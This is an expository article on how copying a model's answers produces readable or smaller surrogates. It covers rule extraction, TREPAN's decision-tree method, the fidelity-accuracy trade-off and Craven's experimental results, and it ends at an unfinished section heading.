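# From TREPAN to knowledge distillation and LIME: how copying a model's answers became a way to explain it and to shrink it

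## Learning one model from another model's answers

An engineer can train one machine learning model to copy another by sending inputs to the original, recording its answers, and training the second model to give the same answers to the same inputs. The second model copies only the original's behaviour, so its internal structure may be completely different. For example, a short list of rules can copy a neural network, or one small network can copy a large collection of them. Some researchers have wanted a copy that people can read, and others have wanted one that costs less to run.

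People who want to explain a model call the copy a surrogate, and people who want to shrink a model call the original the teacher and the copy the student. A global surrogate should match the original on all the inputs it will receive, while a local surrogate should match it only near one input, such as a single patient's record.

### Networks and trees

The simplest models to copy are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "disease" or "okay". Its decision procedure is learned from training examples rather than written by hand. Each example is a case with its correct class, and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the examples. The developers then test the model on cases they kept out of training, called the test set.

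A neural network is a classifier made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range. Craven's doctoral thesis from the University of Wisconsin, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), gives a toy example with five yes-or-no inputs and a single output unit. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the unit answers yes when the sum is above zero. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the answer is yes whatever the other two inputs are. The answer is also yes when inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 5 is off, or when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all on, and it is no in every other case, so these three rules describe the network completely.

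Real networks are harder to interpret. The ones Craven trained to diagnose heart disease from 13 features had 267 weights and biases on average, and the ones for finding protein-coding regions in DNA had 2,641. Even these were small for the time, since an ensemble of twenty networks in the same thesis had more than 10,000. The hidden units between input and output add to the difficulty because they combine several features at once, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others and can even change direction. A hidden unit also does not usually stand for anything a doctor would recognise. A meaningful concept may be spread over many units, each of which may play a part in many other concepts.

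A decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a class, is much easier to follow. Craven's made-up teaching example about heart disease has three tests. The root tests whether the patient's resting electrocardiogram is normal, is abnormal or shows hypertrophy. One of its three branches leads straight to a prediction, and the other two lead to further tests, one of the patient's sex and the other of whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Every patient follows one path down the tree, and the leaf at the end gives the prediction. A cardiologist can check each path and object to it, but couldn't do this with a list of 267 weights.

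### Asking the original

Copying a model requires only a way to query it. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), a theoretical study of learners that can ask questions, defined the relevant kind of query, called a membership query. The learner presents one item and is told whether it belongs to the concept. In Angluin's poker example, the concept is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second, and a query is one particular pair of hands. For a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the answer is no. Angluin also studied stronger queries, such as whether a whole proposed definition is correct, but thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer those correctly.

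When the concept to be learned is the behaviour of a trained model, a membership query is one run of the model on one complete input. The reply is the predicted class or, in some systems, a score. It is correct by definition, even when the model has misdiagnosed the patient, because the copier wants to know what the model does. The copier can make as many queries as computing resources allow, and can make up inputs that appear in no data set. A model used only through its inputs and outputs is a black box, regardless of its internal structure.

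Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, describes a simple version of the procedure for support vector machines, another family of classifiers that people find hard to understand. The procedure splits the data in two and trains the machine on the first part. It then replaces the correct answers in the second part with the machine's answers, and trains an unmodified decision-tree learner on the relabelled data.

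Suppose a model takes n yes-or-no inputs and answers yes to exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible combinations. Angluin proved that a learner who knows this may still need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, each trying one combination, to find the right one. With 20 inputs, that is 1,048,575 queries. In the proof, an adversary answers no every time, so each query rules out at most one combination.

If the learner only has to be approximately right, with high probability, on inputs drawn at random from some distribution, the number of random labelled examples it needs for the same problem grows only in proportion to n. It may never find the one input whose answer is yes, but that does little harm as long as the input seldom appears. Copies of real models can also be wrong on rare inputs, so it matters which inputs they receive.

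### Accuracy and fidelity

Two numbers describe how good a copy is. For an input x, write h(x) for the true answer, f(x) for the original's answer and g(x) for the copy's. The definitions that Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, a short critique of how researchers judged extracted rules, sets out are equivalent to these:

accuracy of the copy = Pr[ g(x) = h(x) ]

fidelity of the copy = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ]

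Accuracy and fidelity are usually measured on a test set. Accuracy is the percentage of cases the copy gets right, and fidelity is the percentage on which it gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct.

Both probabilities are defined only once the distribution of x is specified. Suppose the toy network above is copied by a tree that tests inputs 1, 2 and 3, and answers yes only if input 1 is on and at least one of the other two is on. The tree ignores input 5, so it disagrees with the network when inputs 1 and 5 are both on and exactly one of inputs 2 and 3 is on. That happens in 4 of the 32 possible combinations, so fidelity is 87.5% if all combinations are equally common. If input 5 is never on, fidelity is 100%. If inputs 1 and 5 are always on and the others are coin flips, it is 50%. Angluin's measure of the distance between two concepts also depends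 on the input distribution, because it adds up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the two differ. Fidelity is one minus that sum.

The distribution of inputs matters both when choosing questions to ask the original model and when testing the copy. Sampling evenly from all possible inputs makes sense for someone who wants equally high fidelity everywhere. Craven doubted that a short tree could achieve this in many domains, and preferred questions that resemble real cases, so that the tree would be most faithful where cases occur. Craven then tested the tree on real examples that the extraction procedure had not used. The resulting score measures agreement on ordinary cases, and it may be a poor guide to agreement on unusual ones.

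A copy can also have high fidelity without reproducing anything of interest. Diederich fitted a decision tree to the answers of a support vector machine trained to detect a particular emotion in business news. The tree disagreed with the machine on only 1.7% of the 120 articles used to build it. Under cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the tree to some of the articles and tests it on the rest, the error rose to 13.3%, and the tree missed practically all the positive cases. Only 8 of the 120 articles were positive, so a copy that always answered no would have disagreed with the machine on just those 8, or 6.7%, which is half the tree's cross-validated error.

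It is easy to assume that a faithful copy of an accurate model must be about as accurate as the model. Suppose a teacher is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a copy agrees with it on 90 of the 100. The copy's accuracy can then lie anywhere from 80% to 100%:

| Where the 10 disagreements fall | Teacher's errors that the copy repeats | New errors by the copy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
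| All on cases the teacher got wrong | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Half on the teacher's errors, half elsewhere | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| 1 on the teacher's errors, 9 elsewhere | 9 | 9 | 82% |
| All on cases the teacher got right | 10 | 10 | 80% |

When there are only two possible answers, a copy that disagrees with a wrong answer is right, which is how the copy in the top row reaches 100%. The 82% row shows the accuracy expected if the disagreements were unrelated to the teacher's mistakes. More generally, if the teacher's accuracy is a and the copy's fidelity is φ, and the two add up to at least 1, the copy's accuracy lies between a + φ − 1 and 1 − |a − φ|. The copy's accuracy must equal the teacher's only when fidelity is 100%.

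Zhou called this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the original model makes a mistake, the copy can either repeat it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. This mattered in practice because several groups had found that their extracted rules were more accurate than the original networks. Making those rules perfectly faithful would have lowered their accuracy to that of the networks.

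### Two words from the 1990s

The researchers who first made readable copies of neural networks called their field rule extraction. It began in the late 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems around neural networks and included a routine that explained a simple network's conclusions by producing if-then rules from it. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) sorted the methods by how much of the network's internal structure they used. "Decompositional" methods derived rules from the weights of each unit and then combined them. "Pedagogical" methods treated the network as a black box and related its inputs to its outputs.

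On the toy network, a decompositional method would start from the numbers 6, 4, 4, 0, −4 and −9. A strictly pedagogical method would use only the network's answers. It could try all 32 input combinations, find that 8 produce a yes, and fit rules or a tree to the results. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) explicitly treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through candidate rules. The later program TREPAN builds a decision tree by querying a network.

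Researchers disagreed about whether pedagogical methods could use a network's weights. Corbett-Clark's Oxford thesis, *Explanation from Neural Networks* (1998), allowed this and classified DEDEC, a method that uses the weights to rank the inputs, as pedagogical. Zhou's survey called DEDEC "eclectic", its label for mixtures of the two kinds. The stricter definition, which allows only the network's answers, is more useful because methods that meet it work on any classifier. Many methods that used the weights needed a particular architecture or a special training procedure, and those that took the network apart assumed that its units behaved like on-off switches, which they often do not.

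The strict approach also has a drawback. Doubling every weight and the bias in the toy network leaves all 32 answers unchanged, so no number of queries for its yes-or-no answer could tell the two versions apart. Zhou hoped that faithful rules would show how a trained network actually works, but pedagogical rules can't be expected to do this. They can describe which answers the network gives, but many different mechanisms could produce those answers.

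"Local" is the other word to be careful with. In Craven's thesis, local extraction means writing rules for each unit of a network separately. In one example, the network has three hidden units. The first turns on when inputs 1 and 2 are on, the second when inputs 2, 3 and 4 are on, and the third when input 5 is on. The output is yes if any hidden unit is on. A local method finds these four rules one at a time and then combines them. The thesis calls a method global if it writes rules that relate the inputs directly to the output.

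LIME, introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around one prediction, and since then "local" has meant near one input. A method can be local in one sense and global in the other. LIME is global in the 1996 sense because it relates inputs directly to outputs without using hidden units. A set of unit-by-unit rules that covers every possible input is local in the 1996 sense and global in the newer one.

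### To be read or to be run

Craven mentioned efficiency in classifying new cases as something that might matter in a model, but largely set it aside to concentrate on accuracy and comprehensibility. Others later made copies of models to gain that efficiency. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether it can trust a network's diagnoses. A readable copy that corrects the network's mistakes would hide them from the hospital. If the hospital only wants to replace the network with a program that needs less computation, the corrections are welcome, and agreement with the network matters only so far as it leads to good diagnoses.

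Zhou proposed resolving conflicts between fidelity and accuracy by dropping one of the two measures. On this view, someone who wants to understand the network should ignore the copy's accuracy, and someone who uses the network only as a step towards accurate, readable rules should ignore fidelity. This is not quite the same as the distinction between copies made to be read and copies made to be run, since a doctor may read a tree to learn about heart disease and have no interest in the network behind it. In each case, someone has to decide whether a disagreement between the copy and the original is a fault, and which inputs to check for disagreements.

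## TREPAN: building a decision tree by questioning a network

In the early 1990s, many programs for extracting rules from a neural network generated candidate rules and checked each one against the network. A rule can require an input to be on, require it to be off or ignore it, so n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ candidate rules. That is 243 for the toy network with five inputs and about 3.5 billion for a network with 20. Saito and Nakano, who wrote one of the first such programs in 1988, limited the number of conditions in a rule and skipped combinations that never occurred in the training data. Even so, the search could become too long, because some networks have no short rules that hold without exception.

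Craven and Shavlik replaced this search with learning in their 1994 program, the forerunner of TREPAN. The program learned rules from training examples and from queries to the network, and was more efficient than the usual search. Some rules were ordinary if-then rules, and others used m-of-n tests, which are met when at least m of n listed conditions are true. The tutorial *Understanding the data* lists the method as REAL, short for "Rule Extraction As Learning".

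### Regions and single cases

The 1994 program relied on subset queries, another query type that Angluin had described. A subset query tests a rule by checking whether every input in a region gets a particular class. For a network without hidden units, this takes one calculation, however many inputs the region contains. In the toy network, the lowest possible sum with inputs 1 and 2 on and input 5 off is 1, so the rule holds. Without the condition on input 5, the lowest sum is −3, so the rule fails.

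Hidden units make subset queries much harder to answer. A method developed by Gallant calculates a range of possible values for each hidden unit, then combines the ranges as if the units varied independently. For example, a network might have one hidden unit that is on when input 1 is on and another that is on when input 1 is off, and output yes if either unit is on. Its output is then always yes. But if a rule doesn't specify input 1, Gallant's method allows for both hidden units being off at once, which can never happen. It therefore rejects the correct rule "always yes" and accepts only two narrower rules, one for each setting of input 1.

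TREPAN uses membership queries, each of which presents one complete input. Craven gives three reasons for the change. Membership queries are simpler and cheaper to answer, and they work on almost any type of learned model. The third reason is that the available methods for answering subset queries might confirm only rules that were narrower than necessary, as in the example above. The change gives up some certainty, though. A yes to a subset query covers every input in the region, whereas a thousand identical answers to membership queries leave the rest of the region untested. (Anchors, a 2018 method for explaining single predictions, also judges rules about regions by sampling from them.)

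Craven's experience with the 1994 program also led to the switch from rules to trees. A set of rules can leave some inputs without a class, and those inputs become harder to find as the set grows. A tree classifies every input, so the program only has to find where the tree agrees poorly with the network, which is a much simpler problem. A tree can also start as a single leaf and grow one test at a time, so the user can trade size against fidelity.

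### Growing the tree

Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in a 1996 conference paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Craven's thesis describes a more elaborate version. He chose the name as a metaphor, since a trepan is a surgical saw for cutting into the skull, but it also stands for "Trees parroting networks".

TREPAN starts with a trained network and its training data. It runs every training case through the network and replaces the case's correct class with the network's answer. The tree begins as a single leaf that predicts the network's most common answer for every case.

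TREPAN then keeps a queue of leaves that it may still split. For each leaf, it stores the training cases and some artificial cases that reach the leaf, along with the constraints an input must satisfy to get there. It takes the leaf at the head of the queue, chooses a test for it, and creates a new leaf for each of the two outcomes. It collects a sample of cases for each new leaf and gives the leaf a class. The new leaf joins the queue unless the network appears to give the same answer for every input that reaches it.

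The order of expansion makes little difference to an ordinary tree learner, which has a fixed set of data and decides separately at each leaf whether to continue. It matters for TREPAN because a tree that matched the network completely would often be too large to read, if one existed at all. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, point out that expanding the best leaf first lets the user stop at any point. The priority of a leaf n is

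f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those cases for which the leaf's class matches the network's answer. The program estimates reach by multiplying the fractions of cases that take each branch on the way down. If half of all cases go left at the root and 80% of those go left again to reach a leaf, that leaf has a reach of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

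If that leaf has a fidelity of 0.8, its priority is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Another leaf with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.4 has a priority of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. TREPAN expands the first leaf, although the second agrees with the network half as often. (A fidelity as low as 0.4 is possible only with three or more classes, because each leaf predicts the most common answer in its sample.)

A leaf's priority is the share of all cases that reach it and get a different class from the tree than from the network. The priorities of all the leaves add up to one minus the tree's fidelity, so splitting the first leaf could raise fidelity by at most 8 percentage points, and splitting the second by at most 6. The formula doesn't account for how hard those gains are to achieve. If the network's boundary between two classes runs diagonally across two numerical features, tests of one feature at a time can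 only approximate it in steps, and the leaf may need many splits.

Ordinary tree learners also run short of data towards the bottom of the tree. The heart-disease data covers 303 patients, and Craven used about 273 of them at a time to build a model. After four rounds of even splits, each leaf would have about 17 patients, a weak basis for choosing another test. TREPAN sets a minimum sample size, M. If only m training cases reach a leaf, it generates M − m artificial cases, gets the network's answer for each, and uses the whole sample to choose the leaf's class and any further test.

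The minimum was 1,000 in the conference paper and 10,000 in the thesis. With a minimum of 10,000, more than 97% of the patients used to choose the first test in a heart-disease tree were artificial. The protein-coding DNA data had 20,000 sequences, so choosing the first test required no artificial ones.

### Tests that count conditions

Most tree learners test one feature at each node. TREPAN can use an m-of-n test instead, an idea it takes from ID2-of-3, a tree learner that Murphy and Pazzani published in 1991. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} holds when at least two of its three conditions hold. In ordinary logic this is

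(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A 4-of-10 test written in this way would need 210 groups of four conditions.

To build such a test, TREPAN first finds the best single-condition test. For a feature with several values, it considers each value against all the others, such as "colour is red" against "colour is not red". For a numerical feature, it considers thresholds halfway between neighbouring training values, but only where the network's answer changes from one value to the next.

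The thesis version ranks tests by information gain, which measures how much a test reduces the mixing of classes. Entropy measures this mixing as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each class in a group of cases. The gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy of the two branches, weighted by their size. If the network labels half of a sample "disease" and half "okay", the entropy is 1. A test that divides the sample into two equal branches, one with 80% disease and the other with 20%, leaves an entropy of 0.72 in each, so the gain is 0.28. The conference version used the gain ratio, which corrects for a bias towards tests with many outcomes. Craven later dropped the correction because all of TREPAN's tests have two outcomes.

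The program then tries to improve the best single condition by adding others. It can add a condition and keep m the same, which makes the test easier to pass, or add a condition and raise m by one, which makes the test harder to pass. If the single condition is a, adding b gives 1-of-{a, b} ("a or b") in the first case and 2-of-{a, b} ("a and b") in the second. The conference paper uses a greedy search, which takes the best improvement at each step and stops when no change increases the score.

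The thesis version keeps the two best candidates at each step so that it does not have to choose between a condition and its opposite at the start. Craven's example is a network that computes 2-of-{not a, not b, not c}, which a greedy search starting from a would supposedly miss. But that search could still reach 2-of-{a, b, c}, which splits the cases the same way with the branches swapped. Keeping a second candidate may still help when the best first step does not lead to a good test.

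When there are many possible conditions to add, some will improve the score by chance. The thesis version therefore adds a condition only if a statistical test shows that it significantly changes how the cases are divided. It later removes any condition that can be dropped without reducing the gain. Both versions also forbid the same feature from appearing in two m-of-n tests on one path. Without this rule, finding an input that satisfies the whole path could become a very hard logical problem, and readers would have to work out how the tests interact.

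The thesis prints one of the trees that TREPAN extracted from a heart-disease network. Its root is a 4-of-10 test with these conditions:

- the chest pain is typical angina
- the chest pain is non-anginal
- the peak exercise segment of the electrocardiogram slopes down
- the same segment slopes up
- exercise does not bring on angina
- the patient is female
- fasting blood sugar is above 120 mg/dl
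- the resting electrocardiogram is normal
- fluoroscopy, a moving X-ray, colours no major vessels
- an exercise test called "thal" is normal

The tree predicts "okay" for a patient who meets at least four of these conditions. For anyone else, it tests whether thal is normal and predicts "disease" if it is not. For example, a man might have no chest pain, a flat slope, angina during exercise, normal blood sugar, a normal resting electrocardiogram, no coloured vessels and a reversible defect on the thal test. He meets only two of the ten conditions, the normal resting electrocardiogram and the absence of coloured vessels, so he fails the first test. Because his thal result is not normal, the tree predicts "disease".

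A cardiologist might well ask why high blood sugar counts towards "okay". The tree alone doesn't show whether the network learned this or whether TREPAN added the condition to the test because it happened to improve the score. Someone with access to the network could check by changing only the blood sugar in a range of cases and comparing the network's answers.

### When the tree stops growing

TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when it is confident that the network gives nearly all the inputs there the same answer. If every answer so far is the same, the thesis calculates how many unanimous answers are enough:

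number needed = z²(1 − ε) / ε

Here ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate, and z is a value from the normal distribution that depends on the acceptable risk of a wrong conclusion. The conference paper set both ε and this risk to 0.05, which makes z about 1.645 and the required number of answers 52. The program sends queries until it has enough matching answers or until one differs, in which case the leaf remains a candidate for splitting. A region that passes may still contain exceptions, but they are unlikely to exceed 5% of the cases the program would generate there.

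The user also sets a limit on the number of tests in the tree. When the program reaches it, many leaves may still contain mixed answers, and each simply predicts the most common one. The main settings differed between the two versions:

| Setting | Conference paper | Craven's thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sample at a node | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Score for choosing tests | Gain ratio | Information gain |
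| Candidates kept while building an m-of-n test | 1 | 2 |
| Largest tree allowed | 15 tests | 31 tests |

TREPAN adds one test at a time, so each run produces a series of trees, each extending the one before. In the thesis, Craven held back a tenth of the training data, measured every tree's fidelity on it, and kept the best tree. A final step merges branches whose leaves all predict the same class, which shortens the tree without changing its answers.

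Other tree learners, such as C4.5, grow an oversized tree and then cut it back, because a test that achieves little on its own may make a very useful one possible further down. Craven wanted a small tree and accepted the risk of missing such tests by stopping early, but reported that this did not seem to happen in practice. This may be because an m-of-n test can combine several conditions that would each look weak alone.

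### Drawing the queries

The network can classify any input, but TREPAN can rarely try them all. One of Craven's data sets describes stretches of DNA with 57 positions and four possible letters at each, which allows about 2 × 10³⁴ sequences. TREPAN therefore uses the training data to generate inputs that resemble real cases.

It models each feature separately. For a feature with a fixed set of values, it counts how often each value occurs. If 70% of the training patients are men, each artificial patient is male with probability 0.7. For a numerical feature, it uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each training value and averages the curves:

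f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1 / (σ√(2π))) exp(−(x − μⱼ)² / (2σ²))

In this formula, m is the number of training cases, μⱼ is the value in case j, and σ is the width of each curve, which TREPAN sets to 1/√m. With 100 cases the width is 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01. Drawing a value from the estimate is the same as picking a training case at random and adding a small random error to its value.

The input must also reach the leaf that TREPAN is working on. Constraints on a single feature are easy to meet, because TREPAN only has to draw from the permitted part of that feature's distribution. An m-of-n test is harder because there are several ways to satisfy it. TREPAN picks one of the conditions at random, favoring likelier ones, and makes it a fixed requirement. It repeats this until enough conditions hold, and then draws a value for every feature. To send an input down the "no" branch, it has to make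 n − m + 1 conditions fail, which is seven of the ten in the heart-disease tree.

Craven works through a case with two features. The first, x₁, is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second, x₂, is true half the time. To reach the leaf, an input must have x₁ above 0.4 and pass the test 1-of-{x₁ < 0.6, x₂ is true}. Given that x₁ is above 0.4, the chance that it is also below 0.6 is 1/3, and the chance that x₂ is true is 1/2. TREPAN scales these two numbers to add up to one, so it picks the first condition with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. If it picks the second, it sets x₂ to true and draws x₁ from anywhere between 0.4 and 1. In the example it draws 0.65, and the network receives the input (0.65, true).

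The shortcut does not quite reproduce the joint distribution of the features once the constraints hold, although Craven describes the result that way. If the program drew both features freely and discarded inputs that failed the test, a quarter of the remaining inputs would meet both conditions, but under TREPAN's procedure 40% do. The program therefore generates too many inputs that meet more than m conditions of an m-of-n test and too few that meet exactly m.

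A more serious problem is that TREPAN models features separately and so loses the dependencies between them. Craven calls this the method's one significant limitation. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each on in half the training cases and always have the same value. When TREPAN draws them independently, they differ in half of its queries, although they never differ in the data. With ten such pairs, only one query in 1,024 would have every pair matching. The network's responses to these impossible inputs are real, but TREPAN may use tests in the tree to describe behaviour that no user will ever encounter. The inputs also affect the estimates of reach and fidelity that determine which leaf comes next.

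TREPAN recovers some of the dependencies by re-estimating the distributions further down the tree, using only the training cases that reach a given node. If two features always match and the root tests the first, the second is on in every training case that takes the "on" branch, so a new estimate there reflects the match. This doesn't help with the root's test, which affects every case.

New estimates rest on fewer cases, so TREPAN adopts them only if they differ significantly from the estimates at the nearest ancestor node that has its own. It tests each feature that the path has not already constrained, using a chi-squared test for discrete features and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for numerical ones. Testing many features makes a false positive more likely, so TREPAN applies a stricter threshold to each test. A node with very little data will usually keep the older estimates, even if the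 dependencies there are strong.

Craven suggested other sources of queries that would avoid the problem. Because TREPAN needs only the network's answer, it could use real cases whose correct class nobody knows, such as DNA sequences that biologists have not yet characterised or sensor readings saved from a robot. A good simulator could also supply queries. For data on telephone faults, where several features were known to depend on one another, Craven proposed replacing the separate distributions with a Bayesian network, a model that represents such dependencies.

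### Which models it works on

TREPAN doesn't use the network's weights, so it can copy other kinds of model. Craven and Shavlik gave the example of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare a new case with stored examples and may have no weights. Craven later applied TREPAN to ensembles of twenty networks. In his thesis, he sets two requirements: each input must be a list of feature values, and the output must be a class. The second is fairly loose, because a numerical output can be converted to a class. Weigend and colleagues gave Craven a network that predicted the next day's change in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and TREPAN copied only whether the predicted change was up or down.

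TREPAN needs the training set, or another collection of realistic cases, as well as access to the model, because it estimates the feature distributions from that data. The reader also has to understand the features, since the tree can only test the inputs that the model receives. A tree that tests individual pixels would probably explain very little, even though it would satisfy both of Craven's requirements.

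The method can also describe part of a model. Craven suggested holding some features constant and varying the rest to produce a tree for one context, such as the network's diagnoses of women. This might help when a tree for the whole model would be too complex to understand.

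## What TREPAN's experiments showed about fidelity

Craven tested TREPAN on six classification tasks, on a network that forecast exchange rates, and on another that controlled elevators. He scored every tree on held-out real cases. The figures below come from his thesis except where an earlier paper is named.

### Six classification tasks

Two of the six tasks were to recognise protein-coding DNA and promoters, which are stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene. Two others were to diagnose heart disease and faults on telephone lines. The last two were to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 15 of their votes, and to predict how English words are stressed. In the stress task, called NETtalk, the model takes seven neighbouring letters as input and predicts the stress label of the middle one. Craven chose tasks on which networks were more accurate than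 ordinary decision trees, since otherwise a user could just train a tree. The results therefore don't show how often networks are more accurate.

For five of the tasks, he split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. He split the protein-coding data into four parts, keeping similar genes in the same part. TREPAN copied a single network on every task except the telephone task, where it copied an ensemble of twenty networks.

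Two ordinary tree learners served as baselines, and both learned from the correct classes without consulting the network. C4.5 tests one feature at a time. ID2-of-3+, Craven's improved version of ID2-of-3, uses m-of-n tests. If TREPAN does better than ID2-of-3+, the reason can't simply be that it has m-of-n tests. All the figures in this table are percentages:

| Task | TREPAN's fidelity | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy |
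|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Heart disease | 96.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| NETtalk | 91.0 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 |
| Promoters | 89.1 | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| Telephone faults | 89.3 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| Voting | 96.8 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 90.8 |

Fidelity ranged from 89.1% on promoters to 96.8% on voting. (The thesis's summary gives 97.7% for voting, which conflicts with its results table.) TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks, statistically significantly so on four. They were also more accurate than ID2-of-3+'s on five tasks, significantly so on three. The networks were more accurate than the TREPAN trees that copied them on every task.

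On NETtalk, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN. Craven attributed this mainly to TREPAN's limit of 31 tests per tree. TREPAN's trees averaged 26.2 tests, while those of ID2-of-3+ averaged 137. TREPAN's fidelity rose steadily as its trees grew, which supports his explanation, but he did not try trees with more than 31 tests.

In the heart-disease results, a fidelity of 96.0% means that the trees and networks disagreed on about 12 of the 303 patients. There were only two possible diagnoses, so either the tree or the network was right each time. The networks were 1.3 percentage points more accurate, a difference of about four patients, so they must have been right on about eight of the 12 and the trees on about four. Copying the networks on those four patients too would have raised the trees' fidelity but lowered their accuracy, which is a small case of the fidelity-accuracy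 dilemma.

It is harder to tell how much of the fidelity came from querying the networks, because any two accurate models often agree. C4.5 never saw the networks' answers, yet the accuracies alone imply that its trees agreed with the networks on between 84.5% and 96.3% of protein-coding cases. TREPAN's 94.1% falls within that range. On heart disease, C4.5's trees could have agreed with the networks on at most 90.1% of patients, so TREPAN's trees were certainly closer copies. Craven did not report how often C4.5's trees agreed with the networks, and heart disease is the only one of the six tasks where the accuracies alone show which method's trees were closer copies.

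Craven and Shavlik's earlier conference paper reported lower fidelity on all four of its tasks: 94.1% on heart disease, 85.7% on promoters, 92.4% on protein coding and 95.9% on voting. That version of TREPAN used smaller samples and smaller trees. The networks' accuracy was the same in both sets of results. On promoters, the later trees matched the network's answers 3.4 percentage points more often, but their own accuracy slipped from 87.6% to 87.4%.

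Craven also compared TREPAN with his own decompositional method, MofN-sws, which encourages a network's weights to form clusters during training and then turns each unit into m-of-n rules. On networks trained this way, TREPAN's fidelity was 92.1% on NETtalk and 91.7% on promoters, compared with 91.5% and 89.3% for MofN-sws. Only the difference on promoters was significant. Access to the weights gave MofN-sws no advantage, even on networks trained to suit it, though two tasks are a small sample.

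### What fidelity cost in size

Craven measured the size of a tree in two ways. He counted its tests, and he counted the conditions inside them, so that a 4-of-10 test counts as one test and ten conditions. In this table, the number of conditions is in brackets:

| Task | TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 9.0 (70.5) | 153.3 (153.3) | 63.3 (344.3) |
| Heart disease | 10.7 (24.4) | 15.5 (15.5) | 13.0 (37.2) |
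| NETtalk | 26.2 (68.8) | 87.8 (87.8) | 137.0 (258.0) |
| Promoters | 11.7 (105.5) | 7.0 (7.0) | 13.2 (41.3) |
| Telephone faults | 9.5 (26.3) | 35.0 (35.0) | 215.0 (475.5) |
| Voting | 11.5 (29.7) | 11.2 (11.2) | 7.1 (14.5) |

(For ID2-of-3+ on telephone faults, one table in the thesis gives 109.9 conditions and another gives 475.5. The lower figure is impossible for trees with 215 tests.)

On protein coding, TREPAN's trees were smaller and more accurate than the others. Craven concluded that TREPAN's trees were generally as comprehensible as ordinary trees. But its promoter trees contained 15 times as many conditions as C4.5's, which fits that conclusion badly.

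Users could often get more fidelity by accepting a larger tree, most clearly on NETtalk, but larger trees helped little on promoters and telephone faults. Craven suspected that a decision tree was the wrong kind of description for some networks. The promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, and a tree needs very many tests to reproduce a weighted sum of so many inputs. He proposed versions of TREPAN that would produce other descriptions, such as decision lists, which are if-then rules applied in a fixed order.

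### Removing one component at a time

Craven removed or replaced parts of TREPAN one at a time to find out which ones mattered. He let each version grow trees of up to 31 tests and recorded the trees' fidelity on test cases as they grew.

For a given number of tests, trees without m-of-n tests had lower fidelity on most tasks. On the promoters task, a tree with a single m-of-n test was more faithful than much larger trees that tested one feature at a time. But this comparison favours m-of-n tests, because each one counts as a single test however many conditions it contains.

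On every task, expanding the most promising leaf first gave about the same fidelity as adding a whole level of the tree at a time. Its remaining advantage was finer control over the tree's size, since adding whole levels took the tree from one test to three, then seven, then 15.

The source of the queries had a much larger effect. When Craven sampled them evenly from all possible inputs, fidelity was considerably lower on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults. The drop was especially large on telephone faults, where the program used its tests on parts of the input space that contained few real cases. Because Craven scored every tree on real cases, these results don't show which sampling method would be more faithful on unusual inputs.

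Another version generated no inputs and built the tree only from the training cases, using the network's labels. Fidelity fell on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. On heart disease and promoters, which had only a few hundred cases each, it often got worse as the trees grew. Fidelity changed little on voting or on protein coding, where each training set already contained about 15,000 real sequences.

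On the telephone-fault data, the version of TREPAN without generated inputs reached more than 95% fidelity, compared with 89.3% for the full program. Craven thought this was most likely because TREPAN's generator ignored known dependencies between the features. More than three-quarters of the cases used to choose the tree's first test were generated, so the full program was fitting its tree largely to combinations of features that might never occur on a real telephone line.

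Re-estimating the feature distributions further down the tree did not solve the problem. When Craven switched this step off, the fidelity curves hardly changed on any of the six tasks, including telephone faults. He hoped a Bayesian network would do better, but TREPAN would then also need an inference algorithm to draw inputs that followed the Bayesian network and satisfied every test on the path to a leaf.

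The telephone results compare three query distributions on the same ensembles. Sampling evenly gave the lowest fidelity, sampling each feature from its own distribution gave 89.3%, and using real cases gave more than 95%. A user who saw only the 89.3% figure might have concluded that the ensembles were too complicated for a small tree to describe.

### Two networks built by others

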